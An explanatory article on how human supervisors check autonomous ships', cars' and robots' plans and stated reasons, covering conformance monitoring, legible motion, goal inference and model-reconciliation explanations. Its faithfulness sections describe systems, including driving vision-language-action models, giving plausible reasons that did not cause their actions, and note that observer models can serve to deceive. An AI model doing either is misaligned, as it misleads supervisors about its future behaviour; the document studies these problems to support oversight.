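# Making an Autonomous System's Plans and Reasons Checkable by Human Supervisors

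## What a supervisor has to check

In supervisory control, a machine perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, while a person watches, approves, advises or overrides it. The supervisor may be on site, like an officer on a ship's bridge, or watching screens in another city. Driverless taxis, autonomous ships and mobile robots all depend on some form of supervisory control. Their supervisors need to know what the machine plans to do, why, and whether it follows the plan. Many systems now provide such information as a route drawn on a chart, the name of a manoeuvre, or a sentence giving a reason, but supervisors can check only some of it and have to take the rest on trust.

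Supervisory control is an old term in engineering. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined it as a situation in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer then pursues automatically. The supervisor plans, gives the machine commands, monitors their execution, notices when the machine has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from experience. Sheridan also distinguished the computer that communicates with the human from the computer that runs the process. The link between them typically has limited bandwidth or a time delay, so the supervisor sees only part of the process or sees it late.

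Shipping is going through this change now. *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes seafarers moving from operating a ship on board to supervising it from a centre on shore, which receives the ship's sensor data mainly by satellite. The review lists a lack of transparency among the unsolved problems. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025) points out that remote operators also lose the physical cues they would have on board and depend more heavily on what the technology shows them.

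Monitoring a machine that nearly always works is difficult, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) set out in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers who think people unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. One of those tasks is monitoring, yet vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may handle the plant like a beginner just when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge thought it more serious that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether its decisions look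 "acceptable", and if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far to trust the monitor's judgement. Bainbridge concluded that where a person must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. A reassessment three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found faster and more reliable technology but the same ironies. The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, and a supervisor in a crowded strait has plenty to look at, but the problem of speed applies in both cases.

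A supervisor tries to maintain situation awareness, which *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) models at three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what happens next. A ship's officer notices an echo on the radar, recognises a vessel on a collision course, and foresees where both ships will be in ten minutes. An officer who misses the echo can do nothing at the later levels. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on the whole process. Automation adds to the load because the supervisor also has to track what the machine has detected, how it has classified it, and what it will do about it. A stated plan, in which the system announces what it will do next, helps with projection because the supervisor can read the next manoeuvre instead of guessing it, provided the announcement is reliable.

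### Four questions about one turn

Whether an announcement deserves belief is really four questions:

- Acceptability: is the stated plan safe and lawful in the actual situation?
- Grounding: are the facts that the stated reason cites true of the scene?
- Conformance: does the system's planned path, or its actual movement, match the stated plan?
- Faithfulness: did the stated reason produce the decision?

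Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots under an automatic navigation system. Another ship, four nautical miles east and four north of it, is heading west at the same speed. If neither turns, they will collide in 20 minutes. The system displays a message that it will turn 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind the other ship.

To judge whether the plan is acceptable, the supervisor needs the traffic rules and a picture of the surrounding water. NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026) reprints the collision regulations that cover this encounter. When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. It must act early and make a change large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or radar. A 30-degree turn is large enough here. Subtracting the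 cargo ship's velocity from the crossing vessel's gives the crossing vessel's track as seen from the cargo ship, and the shortest distance from the cargo ship to that track is the closest approach. An immediate 30-degree turn raises the closest approach from zero to about 1.5 nautical miles, with the cargo ship passing behind. A 5-degree turn would raise it to only a quarter of a mile. The rules also forbid avoiding one close encounter by creating another, so the supervisor has to check everything to starboard, including the depth of the water. If the message comes early enough, the supervisor can get most of this from radar and the chart before the turn. The supervisor learns the actual passing distance only later, and the regulations require the crew to keep checking until the other vessel is past and clear.

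To check grounding, a supervisor has to compare the message with the situation at sea. The message refers to a crossing vessel and implies that it poses a risk of collision. Under the regulations, such a risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, and in this encounter it stays at 045 degrees. An officer on the bridge can check this independently of the automatic system by taking a series of bearings and looking through binoculars. This takes a few minutes, and the officer has that much time before the turn. A supervisor on shore can attempt the same check, but the evidence is weaker because the camera images and radar data may come from the same sensors the system used to make its decision. A fault in those sensors would then affect both the decision and the check.

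Conformance involves two comparisons at two different times. Before the ship moves, a person or a program can compare the message with the trajectory, the sequence of future positions that the system has computed for itself. Once the turn begins, anyone with a compass reading or a radar plot can compare the message with the movement. Air traffic controllers have long done the latter, and Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, put the task in mathematical form. A model predicts how an aircraft that follows its clearance should behave. For each observed quantity, such as position or heading, the monitor divides the gap between observation and prediction by the largest deviation it tolerates, then averages the results:

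residual = (1/n) × Σ |observed − expected| / tolerated deviation

A residual above 1 suggests that the aircraft is not conforming. The same calculation works for a ship. Suppose the ship's heading is 6 degrees off with 5 tolerated, and its position is 0.05 miles off with 0.1 tolerated. The two terms are 1.2 and 0.5, and their average is 0.85, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the heading is outside its limit. Reynolds and Hansman mention keeping the terms separate as an alternative. The prediction matters as much as the threshold. A loaded ship responds slowly to its rudder, so a monitor whose prediction assumes an instant turn will raise an alarm over normal handling.

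Checking whether a stated reason is faithful requires evidence of what the system would have done had the crossing vessel not been there, which a bearing or radar plot cannot provide. Developers, independent testers and accident investigators with access to the software can replay the recorded scene with the vessel deleted. If the ship still turns 30 degrees, the stated reason was not needed for the decision. They can do this before the system enters service or after an incident, but the officer on watch ordinarily cannot do it in the minutes before a turn. Even the replay can mislead. If the crossing vessel and a planned change of route were each sufficient for the turn, the ship will still turn with the vessel deleted, although the vessel may have contributed to the original decision. For models that write their reasons as text, researchers can also edit the reason and see whether the trajectory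 changes, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). All such tests are proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, and that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

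### Passing three and failing one

The four questions are independent enough that the cargo ship can fail any one of them alone.

Acceptability fails if a shoal lies across the new course and the planner did not account for depth. The other vessel is crossing, and the ship turns exactly as announced and for the reason given, but it runs aground. Grounding fails if the "crossing vessel" is in fact at anchor and a tracking error shows it moving. The turn is unnecessary but safe and lawful, the ship carries it out, and the false track really was the cause. Conformance fails if the steering gear sticks and the ship turns only 12 degrees, which cuts the passing distance to about 0.6 miles. The plan was still acceptable, the other vessel was crossing, and the ship turned for that reason.

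A failure of faithfulness alone is the hardest to notice. Suppose the ship turns 30 degrees to starboard only because its route already contained that turn, while a separate component writes the messages by naming the nearest traffic. The message gives a crossing vessel as the reason for the turn, and the supervisor sees nothing wrong. If the same vessel later crosses where the route runs straight, the ship will hold its course. An unfaithful reason may do no harm during the manoeuvre it accompanies, but it misleads the supervisor about what the system will do next time.

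Data from driving show that these failures can occur separately. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short reason and then produces a trajectory. Human annotators rejected 50 of the texts. Of these, 43 cited something that the camera images did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent; only 6 of the 50 failed on two counts. Among the 100 sound texts, 26 were followed by a trajectory that departed from the stated manoeuvre. Of the 74 trajectories that matched their text, 2 were still unsafe. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving, but they show that an output can pass one check and fail another, so a supervisor has to make all of them.

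Passing every other check does not show that a system is faithful, and Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a formal reason for this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They model a faithful system as a chain in which each step leads to the next: observation, scene description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and trajectory. If a system works this way, a perfect judge of agreement will find that the links agree with one another. But a system can also compute its trajectory by a route that bypasses the text and still write text that agrees with everything, in which case the reason is a rationalisation after the fact. Consistency checks can therefore expose some unfaithful reasons but cannot certify that a reason is faithful. Foutter and colleagues also define faithfulness more strictly than the list above, since they count a false description of the scene as unfaithful.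 It helps supervisors to distinguish false statements from those that had no influence on the action, because a false track that caused a turn points to a fault in the sensors or the tracking, while a true statement that had no influence points to a fault in the explanation.

### Plausible reasons

Plausibility is how convincing a reason sounds to a person, and a supervisor under time pressure is most likely to judge a reason by it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts plausibility with faithfulness, using the example of an extra component that writes explanations for another model's decisions. If developers train the component on example explanations, it learns to write convincing ones, but nothing in that training ties them to how the model decided. A component trained on experienced navigators' remarks would write "to pass astern of the crossing vessel" in almost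 every encounter like the cargo ship's, because a competent officer would say that. The supervisor's own expertise gives little protection, since the message is what an expert would expect.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion through different reasoning. How much this matters depends on what the listener does with the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. A supervisor who approves a turn because of a well-phrased reason is in a similar position but, unlike the judge, can still check the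 turn itself against the chart and the rules.

### What "intent" means for a machine

Engineers often use "intent" to mean something they can read out of a computer. Reynolds and Hansman, for example, define an aircraft's intent as its current target (such as a heading), planned trajectory and destination. This definition covers what the aircraft is set to do, but not why it chose to do it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the missing part in a way that people can test on behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for it. In one of the paper's examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would not have started the fire if the money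 had been certain anyway. The car was a side effect, because he would still have started the fire if its destruction had been certain anyway. In the cargo ship's case, a supervisor would check whether holding course would have served the system equally well if a safe passage had been guaranteed. If so, the system turned to avoid the other vessel. If it would have turned regardless, it had some other purpose, such as reaching the next point on the route.

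In this sense, a machine's intent is the objective and plan that its choices follow, and the word implies nothing about wishes or consciousness. The behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own model and goals only if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it adapts its behaviour whenever, and only when, it gains by doing so. Simple software may not meet that condition. A program that turns 30 degrees whenever a vessel comes within a fixed distance would turn even if a safe passage were guaranteed, so under the test it would have no intention to avoid a collision, although its designers wrote the rule for that purpose. The test also requires several versions of the same encounter, and a supervisor sees only one. A ship that makes a single turn to starboard could be avoiding traffic, following its route, or doing both, and this ambiguity can remain even when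 designers shape a movement to make its goal easier to infer.

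## Robot motion designed to show where it is going

Designers can make a robot's movement less ambiguous by planning it for the person watching as well as for the task. Most robots' planners look only for an efficient path that avoids collisions, so anything an observer learns from the movement is incidental. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) models the observer mathematically and separates two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and with confidence.

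Suppose a bottle and a can stand close together on a table. A robot hand that reaches straight for the can moves predictably, but for much of the reach it could be heading for either object. A hand that swings wide on the can's side reveals its goal sooner, but someone who already knew the goal wouldn't expect the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hasty hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the note. If only one goal makes sense, the expected motion also reveals the goal, so it is easy to confuse being predictable with making the goal clear.

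A supervisor may want predictable or legible motion, depending on what other information they have. A supervisor who has read and believed a stated plan already knows the goal and only has to check that the machine carries it out. Predictable motion makes that easy, while a swerve meant to reveal the goal could look like a fault. Legible motion is more useful to a supervisor without a stated plan, or a pedestrian who never sees one, because they have to infer the goal from the movement alone.

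### Inferring a goal from half a movement

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of how an observer infers its goal from a partial path. Dragan and Srinivasa base theirs on psychological studies of infants and adults, which suggest that people assume a movement is aimed at the goal it would reach efficiently. A cost function C represents what the observer considers efficient, and in the simplest case it is the distance travelled. S is the starting point, Q is the robot's current position, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to a goal G.

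Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the path from S to Q:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

The last factor is the prior, the observer's belief before the robot moved. To find the other factor, the observer considers every path from S to G and asks what share of them, weighted by probability, starts with the stretch the robot has already covered. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises, so its probability is proportional to exp(−C). Because costs add up along a path, the stretch already covered separates from everything that might follow:

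P(S→Q | G) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q)) × [sum of exp(−C) over all paths Q→G] / [sum of exp(−C) over all paths S→G]

Each sum runs over infinitely many paths (strictly, it is an integral), but the cheapest path and its near neighbours dominate it. A standard approximation, Laplace's method, therefore replaces each sum with a constant times exp(−V), where V is the cost of the cheapest path. The constants cancel, leaving:

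P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The fraction compares the most efficient trip to G that includes the path so far with the most efficient trip to G from the start. The larger the detour, the less likely the robot is to be going to G.

For example, a robot on a warehouse floor could be heading for door A or door B. Each door is five metres from the start, each metre counts as 1, and the observer considers both doors equally likely. The robot has driven two metres straight towards A, and the doors are placed so that it is now three metres from A and five from B. For A the fraction is exp(−2 − 3) / exp(−5), which is 1, because the robot has made no detour. For B it is exp(−2 − 5) / exp(−5), or exp(−2), about 0.135. The probability of A is 1 / 1.135, or about 0.88.

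Legibility depends on how early this probability rises. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a whole path by the average probability of the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, T − t, which falls to zero as the robot arrives.

### Bending the path

One metre along the straight path to door A, the probability of A is only 0.71. The robot can raise it by steering away from door B. The doors are in the same wall, 6.3 metres apart. The table compares three ways of driving the first metre before heading straight for A.

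| First metre | Probability of A after one metre | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards A | 0.71 | 5.00 m |
| 20 degrees wide of A | 0.76 | 5.07 m |
| 51 degrees wide of A, parallel to the wall | 0.78 | 5.44 m |

The gentle bend raises the score by about 0.05 and lengthens the path by seven centimetres. The sharp bend raises the score by less than 0.02 more and adds another 36 centimetres. If the observer's belief at one, two and three metres is weighted 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.81 and the gently bent one 0.84.

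Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds such bends by starting from the most predictable path and adjusting it in small steps that raise the score. Animators deliberately exaggerate movements for the same effect, but here the exaggeration comes from the formula without anyone programming it. Goals that are closer together need a larger bend. With three goals in a row, the straight path to the middle one is already the most legible, because any bend would suggest one of its neighbours. More worryingly, in one of the paper's examples the planner moves the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side separates the two goals better. On a vehicle or a ship, this would mean giving up some safety margin to communicate.

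The formula also lets a robot waste any amount of effort without making the modelled observer less sure of its goal, because the cost of the path so far, C(S→Q), appears in the term for every goal and cancels out. If the warehouse robot drove 50 metres parallel to the wall, the formula would give door A a probability above 0.99, although the robot's whole trip to that door, five metres from where it started, would now be 97 metres long. A person watching would more likely think it had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the total cost of the path to a maximum, β, and call the set of paths below that limit a trust region, because the observer model is credible only there.

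### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between predictable and legible motion with 432 people recruited online. Each video showed a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects placed close together. The human's head was cropped out to hide the gaze. Each character had one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

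Some participants learned the goal beforehand, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible path. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable path 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers.

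HERB was an exception, since people found its legible path at least as predictable as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to approach directly without knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Apparently none of the five shared the idea of efficiency built into the planner.

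A further experiment varied β for the dot on the screen across seven settings, from the fully predictable path up to a limit of 320, and collected 297 usable responses. β explained about 20 percent of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than before. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected them to fall. The timing of the answers may explain this, since at the highest setting people either guessed almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived. In a follow-up, 90 people had to guess after seeing only the first half of a path. They were right more often, and more confident, at 40 than at either extreme. At 320 they were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither goal, a possibility the formula leaves out.

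These experiments support the basic idea for simple scenes and attentive viewers. They used videos with two visible objects, and nothing was at stake. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) applied the method to a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reported better task performance, more fluent collaboration and higher ratings of trust and comfort.

### Goals and plans in symbolic planning

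Much of what a supervisor wants to know concerns a robot's tasks rather than its path. A hospital delivery robot loads items, opens doors and recharges, and its planner works with facts that are true or false, such as "the robot is carrying the samples". Each action has preconditions and effects, and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) extends legibility to this kind of planning and drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. A sensor model describes what reaches the observer, and different actions may produce the same reading.

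Suppose the hospital supervisor's screen shows only which room the robot is in, and the robot could be going to the pharmacy, the laboratory or the laundry. A plan has goal legibility if the readings it produces rule out the wrong destinations. If two routes to the laboratory are about equally efficient, the planner should choose the one through a room the robot would have no reason to enter on the way to the other two. The simplest legibility score is one divided by the number of destinations that still fit the readings, so it rises from a third to one when only the laboratory is left.

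Plan legibility applies when the supervisor knows the goal but cannot tell how the robot is pursuing it. For example, the robot may have to deliver medicine to two wards and collect samples on the way, while the screen reports only "moving" or "loading". Many sequences of actions would produce identical reports, so the planner prefers a sequence whose reports few others could produce. This matters to a supervisor who must stay out of the robot's way or stop it before a particular step. Sreedharan and colleagues, who use some of the terms differently from Dragan, call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, and predictable if its first steps leave few ways of finishing.

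Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply the idea using ordinary planning software. For each candidate goal, the planner computes the cost of the best plan and the cost of the best plan that includes the actions the observer has seen. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 if the actions are efficient for that goal and less than 1 if they are a detour. In the warehouse, the ratio is 5/5 for door A and 5/7 for door B. The method converts these ratios into probabilities using a "temperature", a number that sets how strongly the observer is assumed to react to inefficiency. Door A gets a probability of about 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 0.57 at a temperature of 1. The robot's movement is the same in both cases, so these probabilities say little about an observer's confidence without evidence from real observers.

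Persiani and Hellström also note that the robot must estimate what the observer believes about it, which may differ from both the robot's own model and the observer's model of the task. In tests on standard planning problems, they generally found that legibility reduces efficiency, by amounts that vary with the problem, and that the planner needs an explicit term to balance the two. Sometimes no sufficiently legible plan exists. For example, if a robot must pass through one long corridor to reach any of its destinations, its route cannot show which one it is heading for until it reaches the end.

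### Corridors, roads and shipping lanes

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually see that it is going to the other end, but they need to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared motion that shows the robot's destination with motion that shows its passing side. Forty-five people walked back and forth in a mock hallway two metres wide, placing stickers on boards at each end while a wheeled robot drove towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot's controller. One made the destination clear, three made the passing side clear, and one had no legibility term. Of the three passing-side versions, one kept to a side chosen in advance and the other two adapted to the person's movement.

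Participants rated the version that signalled its destination least competent, at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, against 5.05 for the robot without any legibility term and 5.66 and 5.75 for the two adaptive versions. They also walked less smoothly around it than around the passing-side versions, and some complained that it took the path they were already on. In a straight corridor, the most efficient path to the far end also best reveals the destination, so signalling the destination did not require this robot to move aside early.

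The study is weaker evidence about what people understood, because participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between the five versions. They may have taken the question to be about the destination, which was never in doubt, or the adaptive robots may simply have been better at getting out of the way. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit. Goyal and colleagues represent distraction by a number λ that divides the costs in the observer model. In the warehouse example, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability the model assigns to door A from 0.88 to 0.62, which is a reason to make the robot's signals plainer when observers are likely to be distracted.

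Ships have a similar problem, and the rule that a vessel giving way must turn noticeably already requires something close to legible motion. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) explains that the other vessel must hold its course and speed until the situation is resolved. If the cargo ship in the earlier example turned 30 degrees, an officer on the other vessel would know it was giving way, whereas a 5-degree turn might be a correction for the current. The regulations assign these roles only for pairs of vessels, and the paper describes a planner that extends them to any number. With three ships in the same water, even a large turn may leave it unclear which of the other two the turning ship is giving way to.

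Autonomous vessels can already make such turns. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, all without a collision or a breach of the rules. In one head-on encounter, both vessels began turning to starboard two seconds into the recording, when each first came within the other's planning horizon, and they were side by side eight seconds later. That leaves a supervisor little time to object. The experiment tested whether the two planners could coordinate, not how soon a human watching either vessel would have recognised the manoeuvre.

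A robot's motion can also prompt the observer to respond. In *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024), a ship planner chooses manoeuvres partly to find out how another vessel intends to pass, while still avoiding a collision. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot assists the person steering it. Its motion shows which goal it has inferred for that person, and the share of control it takes shows its confidence in that inference. The operator can then correct a wrong inference before the robot has acted on it for long.

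For road vehicles, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes testing legibility by asking human drivers, during an experiment, to predict an automated car's next move and say whether it will affect them. This checks directly what drivers infer, but the questions can disturb normal driving. Motion is also a limited way to communicate. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared a vehicle that communicated its uncertainty to pedestrians through movement with one that used explicit signals such as text. People rated the explicit signals as more visible and intuitive. On average, they also thought the vehicle seemed more confident when it used explicit signals, even when those signals indicated low confidence.

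### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

An observer can only choose among the goals they have thought of. Suppose the warehouse robot is actually going to a charging point three metres beyond door A, on the same straight line. An observer who has considered only the two doors still gives A a probability of 0.88. If the observer adds the charging point with an equal prior, A and the charging point each get a probability of 0.47. The robot's movement cannot show which of the two it is heading for before it reaches door A, because the efficient path to the charging point begins with the efficient path to the door.

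The observer also needs to know what costs the robot assigns to its possible routes. A spill might block the direct way to door B, so that the lowest-cost route around it has a cost of seven and starts with the same two metres towards A. The robot would then have made no detour for either door, and the correct probability would be one half. An observer who did not know about the spill would still calculate 0.88. The robot could explain its plan by telling the supervisor about the spill, but it could not correct the supervisor's understanding through movement alone. At sea, the cost model has to include the collision regulations, and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes many of their provisions as ambiguous and dependent on context. Two competent officers may therefore expect different manoeuvres in the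 same encounter.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they use software to infer an agent's objective from its actions, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The software needs an assumption about how objectives lead to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how accurate that assumption has to be. If a slight error in it can cause a large error in the inferred objective, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. A small error can have a large effect, as with the spill, where one missing fact turned an even chance into near certainty.

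Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which expresses what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, with whatever biases and mistakes the agent has. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. A robot that always drives to door A may be seeking A competently, but it could also be trying to avoid A with a planner that always picks the worst option, or following a fixed list of moves with no reward at all. More observation cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same movements in every situation.

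Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. The fixed list is among the simplest explanations, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives a pair about as simple as the original, with the opposite goal. Their paper is about inferring human preferences, and they conclude that people who agree about one another's aims must share assumptions about what is reasonable that they did not learn from observation.

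Critics reply that the same argument would count against using simplicity to guide physics, where most people trust it. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and one could construct equally silly divisions there, such as a "law" that simply lists every event. The critics add that the sensible description of an agent may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate its behaviour, in which case a preference for simplicity would find it. Defenders answer that a sensible description must also record which actions are mistakes, and that behaviour does not contain this information. The critics are right that the paper's argument does not prove that the sensible pair is more complicated than the simplest one. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because its description is about as short as the original's, so a rule that prefers short descriptions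 gives almost no reason to choose one over the other.

When explanations of a robot's behaviour agree in every situation, the choice between them doesn't matter to a supervisor who only wants to predict its next turn. But a supervisor has seen only some situations, and explanations that fit all of those can still disagree about the next one. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the robot plans, which its behaviour alone cannot supply. Engineers working with a conventional planner can get this from the cost function and search procedure in the software, an advantage they have over anyone studying humans. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention also relies on such an assumption, that the agent is robustly optimal. All legible motion depends on the system being built to reveal its goal, since, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, the same models of an observer can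 also be used to deceive.

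## A search robot that explains its plan to a supervisor with an outdated map

If a supervisor misreads a robot's route because they don't know about a spill, telling them about it should help. Researchers at Arizona State University built a planning method on this idea. Their main example is a semi-autonomous robot that searches a building after a disaster while a supervisor directs the operation from outside. Both start with the same blueprint, but the robot updates its map as it finds corridors full of rubble and gaps where walls have collapsed. The supervisor still has the old map, so a good route can look like a detour or seem to go through a wall. The robot could report every change, but a supervisor who is busy with the rest of the operation may not be able to take them all in.

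### Meeting expectations or correcting them

The robot can avoid the problem by choosing an explicable plan, which matches what the supervisor expects, even when it has a better plan. Unlike legible motion, an explicable plan is meant for a supervisor who already knows the goal. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a robot that delivers drinks and electronic devices. Carrying both at once is most efficient, but the explicable plan delivers them separately. Every explicable plan that involved a drink was less efficient than the best plan, but people rated the explicable plans as easier to understand. Their expectations were reasonable, since a robot that carries both may spill the drink on the device.

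In a damaged building, the route the supervisor expects may be impassable. The robot can instead keep its own plan and tell the supervisor which facts differ from their map. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) named this approach model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They argued that earlier planners had explained their decisions in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task, which helps a developer debugging the software but not a person with a different model.

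A model M, in this sense, lists the facts at the start, the goal, and the robot's possible actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π according to that model, and is infinite if the plan would not reach the goal. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan. The method uses two models: M_R, from which the robot plans, and M_H, which represents what the supervisor assumes about the robot and its task. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R), but the supervisor may see a better one. An explanation is a set of corrections E after which the supervisor no longer does:

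C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E)

Each correction adds or removes one item in the supervisor's model, and must bring that model closer to the robot's. The item can be a fact about the robot as well as the building. For example, the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm before it drives, or it may topple over. A supervisor who does not know this may think the tucking is a wasted step, so the correction adds that driving requires a tucked arm.

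The equation requires the plan to be optimal because a supervisor who asks "why this route?" usually has another route in mind. Showing only that the robot's route is passable would not explain why it is better than the other one.

### A blocked corridor

Suppose the robot has to reach a room that it could approach from the north, south or east. The supervisor's map shows an open north corridor that would take 10 minutes, a flooded south corridor that would take 12, and a solid wall to the east. The robot has found that rubble blocks the north corridor, the south corridor has drained and now takes 8 minutes, and the east wall has collapsed, opening a 9-minute route. It plans to go south, and the supervisor wonders why it isn't going north.

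| What the robot has told the supervisor | South | North | East | Best route on the supervisor's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 | closed | North |
| North is blocked | 12 | closed | closed | South |
| South has drained | 8 | 10 | closed | South |
| North is blocked, east wall is down | 12 | closed | 9 | East |
| South has drained, east wall is down | 8 | 10 | 9 | South |
| All three | 8 | closed | 9 | South |

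The robot can justify its plan by telling the supervisor either that the north corridor is blocked or that the south corridor has drained. Each correction is a minimally complete explanation, meaning the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the fastest on the supervisor's map. But if the robot mentions only the blockage and the supervisor later hears about the east wall, the plan looks wrong again, because the supervisor's map now shows a 9-minute alternative to the 12-minute south route. If the robot instead says that the south corridor has drained, south stays the best route whatever else the supervisor learns from the robot's map. That correction is therefore also the minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest set that no further correction can undo. In general, a minimally monotonic explanation is at least as long as a minimally complete one, and often longer.

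To find a minimally complete explanation, the software starts from the supervisor's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. Each time, it solves the planning problem again and checks whether the robot's plan has become optimal. It stops at the first set that works, which is therefore the shortest explanation. To save time, it first tries corrections that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the supervisor currently expects.

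The search for a minimally monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and restoring the supervisor's errors. It looks for the largest set of errors that can remain without making any other plan better than the robot's. The explanation must correct the rest. In the example, the supervisor can stay wrong about the north corridor and the east wall, but not about the south corridor. Once a set of errors makes another plan better, the software can ignore every larger set that contains it. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets, and Chakraborti and colleagues found that this shortcut reduced the number examined to between 32 and 128 in four test problems.

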